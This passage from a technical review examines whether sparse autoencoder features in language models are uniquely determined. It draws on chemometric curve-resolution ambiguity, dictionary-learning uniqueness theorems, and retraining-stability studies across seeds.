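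For the rhodium data, the estimate was 0.0029 for spectra and 0.0010 for concentrations. With these values, the feasible set contained only two of the three true spectra, so the tolerance for spectra was multiplied by four. The table compares this case with two others from the same paper.

| Data | Estimated tolerance (spectra, concentrations) | Tolerance used |
|---|---|---|
| Three rhodium compounds | 0.0029, 0.0010 | 0.0115, 0.0010 |
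| Catalytic reaction of an olefin | 0.018, 0.025 | 0.074, 0.101 |
| Simulated reaction with 1.5 percent noise | 0.023, 0.025 | 0.023, 0.025 |

For the simulated reaction, the estimate gave feasible bands that closely matched those of the noise-free data. Sawall and colleagues had to adjust the estimate by hand for both real data sets. With the rhodium compounds, they could compare the result with spectra they already trusted. In 2025, Sawall, Andersons and colleagues had used a tolerance of 0.01 for both factors on the same rhodium data, about ten times the value later used for concentrations.

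The olefin data also contained a systematic error in the baseline, the signal level where nothing absorbs. With this error, nonnegative factorizations existed but made no chemical sense, while the chemically plausible one had broad negative regions and fell outside the feasible set. Raising the tolerance enough to include it would have made the set too wide to be useful, so the researchers corrected the baseline a second time, which changed the data only minimally.

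The measured ambiguity depends on the tolerance. In the worked example, the position $x$ of spectrum 1 can range from 0.9 to 2.5 under strict nonnegativity. A tolerance of 0.01 widens this interval to 0.88 to 2.55, and a tolerance of 0.1 widens it to 0.74 to 3.06, which is 45 percent wider than the strict interval. A report of the width therefore needs to state the tolerance, and Sawall and colleagues advise varying it to see whether the feasible set remains stable.

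### Why repeated runs understate the range

Running a fitting program several times from different starting points is easier. If two runs fit equally well but return different factors, the answer is not unique. The starting point matters for MCR-ALS in particular, as Olivieri and Omidikia (2020) discuss in *Initialization effects in two-component second-order multivariate calibration with the extended bilinear model*. However, the differences between runs give only a lower bound on the width of the range, because a program does not sample the feasible set evenly.

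For example, chemists can start MCR-ALS from the purest measured spectra. In the worked example, these are samples 1 and 3, which already reproduce all the data exactly with nonnegative amounts, so the program stops at $a = b = 1/4$. A hundred such runs would all give the same two wrong spectra, even though the share of substance 1 can be anything from 26 to 74 percent. Random starting points would reveal the ambiguity here, but they would not help if the objective favoured this wrong solution, as the L1 penalty does.

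Schröder, Sawall and colleagues, in *Comparative multivariate curve resolution study in the area of feasible solutions*, compared different programs instead of repeated runs. They simulated a reaction whose first rate constant was 4. Three programs that fit a rate law estimated this constant as 5.31, 3.60 and 4.34, and all three reproduced the data with relative errors below 0.002 percent. Schröder and colleagues also note that programs requiring only nonnegativity and a good fit could in principle return any feasible solution, but sometimes tend toward the purest measured spectra.

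MCR-ALS can move away from the true profiles even when it starts from them. *Weighted multivariate curve resolution alternating least squares* (Ahmad, 2023) describes how its solution drifts toward the centre of the data when mixtures far outnumber a few nearly pure samples. Several runs could therefore agree on the same wrong answer.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of uniqueness than a narrow band, because finding the band involves searching for the most different solution that still fits, and ordinary reruns don't include that search.

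### What this means for sparse autoencoders

Retraining an SAE with new seeds can likewise prove that its dictionary is ambiguous, but it gives only a lower limit on the ambiguity. Mapping the full range is not feasible, because chemists' maps cover systems of up to about four components and SAEs have thousands of features. When there are more features than dimensions, the alternatives also include dictionaries that are not related to the original by any invertible matrix $T$.

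A search for extremes is more realistic, and it could be modeled on MCR-BANDS. A researcher could train a second SAE with a loss term that rewards it for differing from the first, and cap both its reconstruction error and its number of active features. Separate caps would prevent the second SAE from gaining accuracy by giving up sparsity.

The caps have the same role as the tolerance in FACPACK. SAEs never reconstruct activations exactly, so the researcher has to decide how much extra error still counts as an equally good fit. The variation in error between ordinary training runs would be a natural guide. Unlike Sawall and colleagues, the researcher has no trusted profiles for checking whether a cap is too strict.

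FACPACK's feasibility test also suggests a way to examine one important feature. The researcher would turn its direction by a fixed angle, hold it there, retrain everything else and check whether the SAE still meets the caps. Repeating this for larger angles would show how far the direction can move. In a wide dictionary, another feature could take over the original direction, so the test would have to keep all other features away from that direction.

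Finding a very different dictionary within the caps would prove that the features are ambiguous. A failed search would be weaker evidence that they are unambiguous, because the optimiser might have missed such a dictionary. About 3 percent of the optimisations that Neymeyr and colleagues ran for their counterexample failed, even with only three components.

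## Sparsity when features outnumber dimensions

When features outnumber dimensions, even a known dictionary can leave the code ambiguous, and a sparsity rule does not always settle it.

Take three feature directions in a plane: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The activation (2, 1) could be two units of (1, 0) plus one unit of (0, 1). It could also be one unit of (1, 0) plus 1.41 units of the diagonal. These are the two ends of a continuous range of nonnegative codes, all of which reproduce (2, 1) exactly:

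$$z = (2-t,\;\; 1-t,\;\; \sqrt{2}\,t), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The codes at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ have two active features each, and all the others have three. Minimising the number of active features therefore leaves two candidates, and a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ could return either. The L1 penalty falls steadily from 3 at $t = 0$ to 2.41 at $t = 1$, so minimising it selects the code with the diagonal. If the network had added (1, 0) and (0, 1), this code would be wrong even though the dictionary was right.

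Without a sparsity constraint, a dictionary of $K$ features in $N$ dimensions leaves at least $K - N$ numbers undetermined in every code. The largest dictionary that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small leaves at least 97,536 undetermined for each token.

### When a sparse code is unique

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. In the example, the spark is 3, because any two directions are independent but all three are dependent.

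An activation has at most one code with fewer active features than half the spark. Suppose two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $k$ active features, give the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, where $D$ is now the dictionary with one direction per column. The difference $z - z'$ has at most $2k$ non-zero entries. If $2k$ is below the spark, the directions for those entries are linearly independent, so $z = z'$. In the example, this result covers codes with one active feature. The activation (2, 0) has only one such code, but (2, 1) needs two active features, so the result doesn't apply to it.

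The spark cannot exceed $N + 1$, and directions chosen at random reach that value. In GPT-2 Small, random directions would have a spark of 769, which guarantees that codes with up to 384 active features are unique. An average token has about 44 active features, well within this limit. But the spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent group of features in the dictionary, so three features in one plane lower it to 3, and two exactly opposite directions lower it to 2. The guarantee then covers codes with at most one active feature, although most codes might still be unique.

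The spark also does not account for noise. Two directions one degree apart are linearly independent, but an error of less than 2 percent can turn one unit of the first into one unit of the second.

*Mutual coherence* is an alternative that tolerates noise and is easy to compute. For directions of length one, it is the largest absolute inner product $\mu$ between any two of them. Any $2k$ directions are independent, by a safe margin, if $(2k - 1)\mu$ is well below 1. In the example, $\mu$ is 0.71, which again guarantees uniqueness only when one feature is active.

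Low coherence is hard to achieve in a wide dictionary because many directions cannot all be far apart. The Welch bound gives the lowest possible coherence for a given number of directions and dimensions. For 98,304 directions in 768 dimensions it is 0.036, so a proof based on coherence could cover codes with at most 14 active features, even if the directions were spread perfectly. Shi and colleagues explain that this limit comes from the proof method. When features far outnumber dimensions, proofs based on coherence only cover codes whose number of active features is at most roughly the square root of the dimension, and proofs based on stronger properties can cover codes with more.

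The best known of these is the *restricted isometry property*. It requires that the dictionary nearly preserve the length of every sparse code:

$$(1-\delta)\,\lVert z \rVert^2 \;\le\; \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\delta)\,\lVert z \rVert^2$$

If this holds for every $z$ with up to $2k$ non-zero entries, with $\delta$ below 1, codes with $k$ active features are unique. It also limits the effect of errors, since two such codes that each reconstruct the same activation to within a distance $\varepsilon$ can differ by at most $2\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\delta}$. This argument uses only the left-hand inequality, and Peng and colleagues base their definition of a dictionary on that inequality alone.

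Random directions satisfy the property with high probability when $N$ is at least $C\,k \log(K/k)$ for some constant $C$. With $K = 98{,}304$ features and $k = 44$ active, $k \log(K/k)$ is about 340, so $N = 768$ dimensions would be enough if $C$ were no larger than 2.2. Nobody can check the property directly for a trained dictionary of this size, because that would mean testing about $10^{305}$ groups of 88 features. Nelson and colleagues therefore check only combinations that occur, as part of a training method designed for stability.

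### When the dictionary is unknown too

Suppose each activation combines two of five features in a space of four dimensions, and any four of the five directions are linearly independent. Each of the ten possible pairs spans a plane. The planes of pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} meet only along the direction of feature 1, while those of {1, 2} and {3, 4} meet only at the origin. Anyone who knew the ten planes could therefore find all five directions by intersecting them. Manne's theorem on chromatography windows uses the same kind of intersection.

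In chromatography, time shows which spectra belong together. Linear dependence can do the same for activations. Three activations from the same plane are always linearly dependent, and three from different planes are normally independent. With enough data, one could look for dependent triples, group them into planes and intersect the planes. The data therefore contain enough information to identify the features, although the search would take very long in a large problem.

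Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein proved a uniqueness theorem of this kind in 2006. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) lists its assumptions. The dictionary must have a spark above $2k$, and every activation must have exactly $k$ active features. With $m$ features in the dictionary, each of the $\binom{m}{k}$ possible combinations must occur in at least $k + 1$ activations. Any $k + 1$ activations with the same combination must span $k$ dimensions, and any $k + 1$ with different combinations must span $k + 1$.

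The competing dictionary and its codes must also meet these conditions, so the theorem does not rule out a competitor that breaks them, such as a dictionary with two parallel directions.

Hillar and Sommer removed this restriction. They require only that the competitor have the same number of features and use at most $k$ of them per activation. In the example, they would take 20 activations from each plane. The competitor also has only ten pairs of features, so at least two of the 20 must use the same pair. Those two activations span the plane, so the competitor's pair spans it too. Repeating this for all ten planes matches every plane of the true dictionary with a plane of the competitor. They then prove, in their main lemma, that the feature directions must also match, up to order and scale.

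The number of samples depends on how the codes arise:

| Codes | Samples that suffice | Five features, two active |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed to work for every dictionary with a large enough spark | $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ | 200 |
| Random strengths, $k+1$ samples for each combination | $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | 30 |
| Random strengths and random combinations, 95 percent chance of success | $20\,(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ | 600 |

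Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) assumed that the number of features is known and that the codes are random, both in which features are active and in how strongly. Their dictionary is square, meaning it has as many features as dimensions. Under these assumptions, the number of samples needed to identify the dictionary grows only slightly faster than the number of features, so the data need not contain every combination of active features. They also gave an algorithm that finds the dictionary in polynomial time if the codes are sparse enough. Because the dictionary is square, their result doesn't cover superposition, where features outnumber dimensions.

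The counts in the table become impractically large at the scale of an SAE. With 98,304 features and 44 active, the count in the middle row is about $10^{167}$ samples. These counts are sufficient but not always necessary, because isolating a feature's direction takes only two combinations that share that feature and no other. In the example, the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 1} would isolate all five directions, so the other five pairs are not needed for this step.

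Nelson and colleagues make a weaker assumption of this kind. For every feature, two independently drawn codes must have some chance of sharing only that feature. For every pair of features, there must also be some chance that one code contains the first, the other contains the second, and the codes share no features. The assumption fails if a feature appears only in one fixed combination or if two features are always active together.

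### What a one-step encoder can compute

The uniqueness theorems cover every possible code, but an SAE can use only those that its encoder can produce with one linear map and one nonlinear step.

The three-direction example shows what such an encoder misses. For any activation $(x, y)$ with nonnegative entries, the exact code with the smallest L1 penalty is

$$z_1 = \max(x-y,\,0), \qquad z_2 = \max(y-x,\,0), \qquad z_3 = \sqrt{2}\,\min(x,\,y)$$

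A ReLU encoder can compute $z_1$ and $z_2$ exactly. It cannot compute $z_3$, because the smaller of two numbers is not a linear function with its negative values cut off. Adding one hidden layer would let the encoder compute $z_3$, since $\min(x, y) = y - \max(y - x,\, 0)$.

The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the encoder's code and the best code. An SAE is "amortised" because it learns one function for all inputs instead of solving an optimisation problem for each. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that the gap cannot be zero when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active at once. Their theorem applies even where compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees that the correct code can be found. The encoder's raw values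 are linear functions of the activation, so they vary in only $N$ dimensions. The correct codes span more dimensions, and the nonlinear step cannot recover all of them. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) likewise treats an SAE as an approximation to sparse coding that is exact only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough.

O'Neill and colleagues compared an SAE with *sparse coding*, which optimises each code separately, on synthetic data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding matched the true codes over 10 percent better than the SAE and the true directions about 10 percent better. This suggests that a weak encoder can harm the dictionary as well as the codes.

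On GPT-2 Small, they trained three dictionaries of 16,896 features on the activations of layer 9:

| Method | Normalised squared error | Average active features | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a one-step encoder | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% |
| Encoder with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% |
| Iterative sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6 | none |

A dead feature never activates. For sparse coding, the count of active features excludes values below 0.00001. The encoder with a hidden layer achieved a lower error with fewer active features, so the one-step encoder had not found the best codes available to an SAE. The sparse coding result is harder to interpret because it has a higher error but about half as many active features, and O'Neill and colleagues did not optimise that method for the experiment.

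Researchers kept encoders simple partly because a stronger encoder could invent features that the network does not use. In one test, a language model described features and another used the descriptions to predict when they fire. Features from the hidden-layer encoder had a median score of 0.83, against about 0.6 for the other two methods. This suggests that features from a stronger encoder can still be interpretable, but it does not show that GPT-2 uses these features.

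### When the best SAE is the right one

Even after accounting for the encoder's limits, the SAE with the lowest loss might not contain the true features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied this with a simplified SAE that has no bias or sparsity penalty and whose encoder and decoder share the same directions. They proved that the true dictionary is optimal for this SAE when the true directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons.

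The codes can still be wrong. In one of their examples, feature 1 has its own dimension, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along another. True strengths of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) become (0.5, 0.2, 0). Feature 2, the strongest, now looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 has disappeared. No encoder could correct this from the activation alone, because strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 in opposite directions produce the same activation as 0.2 and 0.

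Their other example uses the three directions 120 degrees apart. The SAE turns true strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) into (0.3, 0, 0). Here the encoder causes part of the error, since sparse coding would find the sparsest exact code, (0.4, 0.2, 0). The rest comes from superposition, because subtracting 0.3 from all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged.

Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE fully recovers the data's features, and that the solution is unique when the SAE has exactly as many features as the data. Their theorem covers only the limit in which the probability that a feature is active approaches zero. Almost every non-zero activation then contains a single feature, much as a pure sample in chemistry contains a single compound. The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most $2N$ directions in $N$ dimensions can satisfy this,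 which allows at most 1,536 features in GPT-2 Small, far fewer than in the dictionaries researchers train.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) examines which dictionaries reach zero error and where training can stall. It approximates the loss by adding up the errors on inputs that each have one active feature. The bound on this approximation's error assumes that inputs have at most one active feature on average.

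An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly without learning any of the true features. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE has learned $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and their opposites. A ReLU encoder that uses these same four vectors reconstructs every activation exactly. But it activates two features for an input that contains only one true feature, so a strict enough sparsity rule would exclude it.

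Training can also stop short of the best solution. In an example from Tang and colleagues, an SAE has two features to represent the true directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), but one fires for both inputs and the other is dead. The live feature reconstructs both inputs as (0.5, 0.5), with a total squared error of 1. Adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce this error. No single direction can reconstruct both inputs with a total error below 1, so an improvement would require the dead feature, which receives no gradient.

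They call such points *spurious partial minima*. They prove that one exists for every way of dividing the true features among the learned ones, provided that an encoder can produce the division and at least one learned feature responds to several true ones. The proof does not establish how often training ends at one of these minima. Reviving dead features is one way to escape them. In an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3.1 8B, resetting dead features during training led to a lower final loss.

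Tang and colleagues also built a benchmark with 1,000 known directions in 768 dimensions and about ten active per input, which is outside the range of their approximation. Each SAE had 16,000 features, and a true direction counted as recovered if its similarity to a learned one exceeded 0.95. The TopK SAE recovered 85 percent of the true directions. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none, with average best matches of 0.21 and 0.24, compared with about 0.15 for 16,000 random directions. All three had the same data, so the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs failed because of the training method, not because of missing information.

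### A training method with a recovery guarantee

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, proved results about both uniqueness and training. Their uniqueness theorem requires:

- a small, fixed limit on the number of active features per input;
- strengths that are not too small when a feature is active;
- directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another;
- low co-occurrence, meaning that no feature accompanies another on more than a small fraction of the latter's inputs. For $n$ features, this fraction must be well below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

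Under these conditions, the inputs that contain a given feature have little else in common, so a suitable weighted combination of activations is close to that feature's direction. The theorem does not assume a known number of features. A competing dictionary may split a true feature into several, but combining the pieces must approximately recover the original direction.

They analyse a training method that adjusts each SAE feature's bias to control how often it fires. For a simplified version with a fixed bias and randomly drawn true directions, they prove that training finds every true feature in a constant number of steps, provided the true features are all reasonably common and strong and the SAE is very wide. With three equally strong features active per input and each SAE feature firing on 1 percent of inputs, the proof's width formula requires about a million SAE features per true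 feature, although some of their simulations succeeded with three or fewer. The proof treats SAE features as learning independently. In practice, once an SAE feature has learned a true feature, that true feature no longer contributes to the error, so other SAE features can learn something else.

The co-occurrence limit also seems to matter in practice. In simulations with 256 features, recovery dropped sharply as co-occurrence approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or about 6 percent. The basic method also recovered far fewer features when their frequencies were uneven, with half occurring less than 0.3 times as often as the others. A version that gives groups of SAE features different target frequencies performed better.

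### Real activations

The classical uniqueness theorems assume that the dictionary reconstructs the data exactly. The normalised error of 0.061 on GPT-2 Small means that the error vector is roughly a quarter as long as a typical activation. If the dictionary had the restricted isometry property with $\delta = 0.5$, two codes with that error could differ by up to 0.7 times the activation's length, which is at least about half the code's length. The actual difference might be much smaller, but the guarantee would not rule out two quite different explanations of the same token. Errors also make it harder to identify the planes that the uniqueness proofs rely on, because three activations from the same plane are no longer exactly linearly dependent. Chemists have the same difficulty when they estimate local rank, but with a handful of components instead of dozens.

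With 98,304 features, the theorem of Chen and colleagues assumes that no feature is active on more than 0.3 percent of the tokens where another is active. If features were independent, any feature active on more than 0.3 percent of all tokens would violate this assumption, because it would accompany every other feature that often. Language also contains strong dependencies. A feature for a programming language will usually be active together with one for code, and a nested feature always accompanies its parent. Real activations therefore almost certainly violate the assumption for some pairs, and the theorem then gives no guarantee for the remaining features either.

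*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every local optimum of L1 dictionary learning must meet, without assuming a true dictionary. The analysis uses ideal codes instead of a one-step encoder. For a pair of features, the condition compares the angle between them with the range of strengths that one covers while the other is off. For example, suppose feature 2 has an average strength of 1 and is sometimes 0, but never falls below 0.5 while feature 1 is off. The two directions must then be at least 60 degrees apart. If they are closer, a small change to the features will lower the loss, so training would move away from this solution even if the network used both features. If feature 2 is sometimes off together with feature 1 and sometimes strong without it, any angle is allowed.

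Two features can thus be highly correlated and still stable if they are also off together often enough. Dorrell found that real SAEs meet the conditions on their training data and increasingly fail them on data further from it. This suggests that training gets close to a local optimum specific to the training data. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so meeting them does not show that the optimum is unique.

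Hillar and Sommer's theorem assumes that any competing dictionary has the same number of features as the true one. Nobody knows that number for a language model, and a larger dictionary can fit the same data with different features. In the example with five features and ten planes, a dictionary with 20 features could have two directions in each plane, slightly wider apart than the true pair. It would reconstruct every activation exactly, using nonnegative codes and at most two active features, yet contain none of the five true directions. Peng and colleagues address this problem by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

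The theorem of Chen and colleagues excludes the dictionary with 20 features because the two directions assigned to a plane would almost always be active together, which violates the co-occurrence limit. The loss of an ordinary SAE includes no such limit. With a TopK SAE at $k = 2$, the loss does not favor the true dictionary over this one, because both give the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features.

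## What comes back when an SAE is retrained

No uniqueness theorem covers an SAE trained on a real language model, so researchers measure how stable the features are by retraining with different random seeds. Two of the results look contradictory. In one study, two runs shared only 30 percent of their features, while in another the average similarity between two runs was about 0.80.

### Matching two dictionaries

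The test has four steps:

1. Train two SAEs with the same design, settings and data, but different seeds.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between every feature direction in the first SAE and every one in the second. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.
3. Match the features, because each run lists them in an arbitrary order.
4. Average the similarities of the matched pairs, or count how many pairs exceed a threshold.

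The third step can be done in two ways. Suppose run A and run B have three features each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature of A with its most similar feature in B. It pairs both A1 and A2 with B1 and leaves B2 unmatched, for a mean similarity of 0.78. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. It pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1 and A3 with B3, for a mean of 0.75.

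An SAE feature also has an encoder direction, which helps determine when the feature fires. In many SAEs, the encoder and decoder directions start out identical but can diverge during training. Paulo and Belrose therefore run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoders and once on the encoders. They count a feature as shared only if it has the same counterpart in both matchings and both similarities are at least 0.7. This rule still compares directions, not codes.

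The runs must start from different weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched features between neighbouring layers in that collection, and Paulo and Belrose think their success probably depended on the shared seed.

### The features that failed to return

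Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four language models (Pythia 160M, GPT-2, SmolLM and Llama 3.1 8B), each with its own text collection. In their main experiment, they trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of Pythia's sixth MLP block, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for each SAE. Two runs shared 42 percent of their features. On an MLP block of Llama, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30 percent.

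On Pythia, the similarities formed two clusters, one of close matches and one of pairs with little in common. Using nearest-neighbour instead of one-to-one matching barely changed the share of close matches.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35 percent of the features in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of runs grew, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it better than one that falls to zero. Some features might therefore have no counterpart, however many SAEs one trains.

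Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features per token, and it increased with longer training. In Pythia, it was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty had more overlap than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. (A Gated SAE uses separate computations for whether a feature fires and how strongly it fires.) Earlier studies of ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90 percent of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries.

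Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between retrained SAEs to the many local optima of the loss. They suggest that TopK makes the problem worse because a feature's activation jumps to zero when it drops out of the top $k$.

Many of the unmatched features looked meaningful. A language model wrote a description of each feature from examples of text that activated it. A model then tried to separate 100 passages that activate the feature from 100 that do not, using only the description. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features that appeared in more runs tended to score higher, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well.

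One unmatched feature, for example, fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its assigned counterpart in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on single characters inside longer words. By contrast, a pair with a similarity of 0.97 fired on adverbs of frequency such as "often" in both runs. Paulo and Belrose chose unmatched examples that had a good description in one run and a poor one in the other, so these examples are not typical, but they show that a single run can miss an interpretable feature.

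### The case for consistency

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such instability is not inevitable and that researchers should routinely report consistency between runs. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. For two dictionaries of $n$ features with directions $a_i$ and $b_j$, it is

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\cos(a_i,\,b_{\pi(i)})\bigr|$$

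where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one matchings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one. Because of the absolute value, two opposite directions count as a perfect match. If codes cannot be negative, opposite directions are different features, so the score can be somewhat too generous.

Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features, 500 million tokens and three seeds. TopK SAEs scored highest, at 0.82, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty scored lowest, at 0.47. On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 features and two seeds, TopK SAEs scored 0.79 and ReLU SAEs scored 0.57.

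In the TopK SAEs on Pythia, features that fired more often returned more reliably:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The most frequent features returned in every run and the rarest returned in none, but many unmatched features fired more often than the average for features that returned in every run.

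Song and colleagues also checked whether similar directions have similar meanings. A language model wrote descriptions of matched features from two runs, and another rated on a scale from 1 to 10 how closely the two descriptions agreed. Twenty pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and 20 pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

They use Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem to explain why TopK SAEs can be consistent, and prove that the learned dictionary has a large enough spark for the theorem to apply if the SAE reconstructs its training data perfectly and those data produce every possible sparse code. Real SAEs meet neither condition, so the theorem does not explain the empirical score of 0.82.

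### Why the two figures differ

The share of matched pairs of features with similarity above a threshold is different from the average similarity. The table shows two invented comparisons, each with five matched pairs.

| Similarities | Mean | Above 0.7 | Above 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69, 0.69, 0.68, 0.68, 0.66 | 0.68 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.62 | 60% | 60% |

The first comparison has the higher mean, but none of its features count as shared at a threshold of 0.7. Lowering the threshold slightly makes all of them count. In the second, three features return almost exactly and two do not return at all, so a small change in the threshold doesn't alter how many count as shared.

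Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, report similar disagreements for small SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. With one training recipe, 48 percent of features had a nearest neighbour in another run with similarity above 0.7, but only 1.7 percent passed the strict test on encoders and decoders. Another recipe had a slightly higher mean similarity (0.51 versus 0.48), but only 7 percent of its features had a neighbour above 0.7.

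The choice of measure does not explain the whole gap between the two studies, because the SAEs in Song and colleagues' study were also more alike. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia experiment, the average similarity was 0.72 for features whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest. The mean over the whole dictionary must therefore be below 0.72, while Song and colleagues measured 0.82. The similarities that Song and colleagues list also imply that more than half of their decoder directions matched above 0.7.

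Several differences in training could have contributed:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations in Pythia 160M | output of the sixth MLP block | residual stream after layer 8 |
| Features | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | 500 million |
| Result for TopK | 42% shared | mean of 0.82 |

Paulo and Belrose's findings suggest that Song and colleagues' smaller dictionary should raise their score and their shorter training should lower it. Song and colleagues also tried six values of $k$ from 20 to 640 and reported the result for $k = 20$, which had the highest PW-MCC. Their score is therefore evidence of what careful tuning can achieve, as they intended, but not of how stable an SAE is when its settings are chosen for other reasons. Dictionary size alone cannot be decisive, since the larger SAEs on Gemma still scored 0.79.

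The studies also disagree about which design is more stable. Song and colleagues attribute the 30 percent figure to standard ReLU SAEs, but the Llama SAEs behind it used TopK, the design that scored best in their tests. Dead features may explain part of the disagreement, because the ReLU SAEs in their study had many features that fired rarely or never, and these lowered the average. For now, any claim that ReLU or TopK is the more stable design needs to specify the rest of the training recipe.

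### Similar performance with different features

Two SAEs can perform equally well with different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. In two of the three example pairs they print, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs. This would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same weights, so their features were probably more likely to match than those of SAEs trained from different seeds.

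For a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active features instead of the number on each token, the results on Gemma-2-2B were:

| Training tokens | Encoder and decoder choose the same counterpart | Both similarities also exceed 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The SAE trained on 5 million tokens already preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference SAE, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features will reappear when an SAE is retrained. Being paired in both matchings is also weak evidence that two features represent the same thing when their similarity is low. In one such pair from a ReLU SAE, the first feature responded to the word "average" and the expressions around it, and the second responded to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code.

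Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, claim that the effects of features can be stable even when the features are not. They studied small networks that solve differential equations. Each network takes a position and a time and returns the solution's value there. They trained three networks for each of six equations, then three 512-feature SAEs on each network's last hidden layer, which has 128 units.

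The mean matched similarity between SAEs was 0.35, and only 1.5 percent of features exceeded 0.7. Even 0.35 overstates the agreement, because two sets of 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would match at about 0.25. With so many candidates, some are always fairly close.

To measure a feature's effect, Patil and colleagues subtracted its contribution from the hidden layer and mapped where the output changed. They calculated the smallest fraction of the map that contained 80 percent of the change. They report that this fraction varied little between networks for four of the six equations, with a standard deviation below 0.05. They conclude that localised effects belong to the network's representation and not to a particular SAE.

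The evidence for this is weak. The table they cite lists spreads between 0.11 and 0.33. The comparison is also between separately trained networks, not between SAEs trained on the same network, and it measures how concentrated an effect is, not where it occurs. Moreover, the output layer is linear, so removing feature $k$ changes the output by

$$\Delta u(x,t) = z_k(x,t)\,\bigl(W_{\text{out}}\,d_k\bigr)$$

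where $z_k$ is the feature's strength and $d_k$ its direction. The factor in brackets is the same at every position and time, so the map of the effect has exactly the shape of the feature's own activity. All the SAEs behind these concentration figures had the same L1 penalty, which favours sparse activity. Similar concentration across runs could come from that penalty alone. A better test would train several SAEs on one network, choose the feature that best tracks a given physical quantity in each, and compare the maps point by point.

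### Reading a match or a mismatch

When two runs learn different dictionaries, the training procedure has not determined the dictionary, but both runs may still have learned the true features. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 features on synthetic data made from 80 known features. The best match for each true feature had an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77. Each run had learned several good versions of some true features, and the surplus versions differed between runs.

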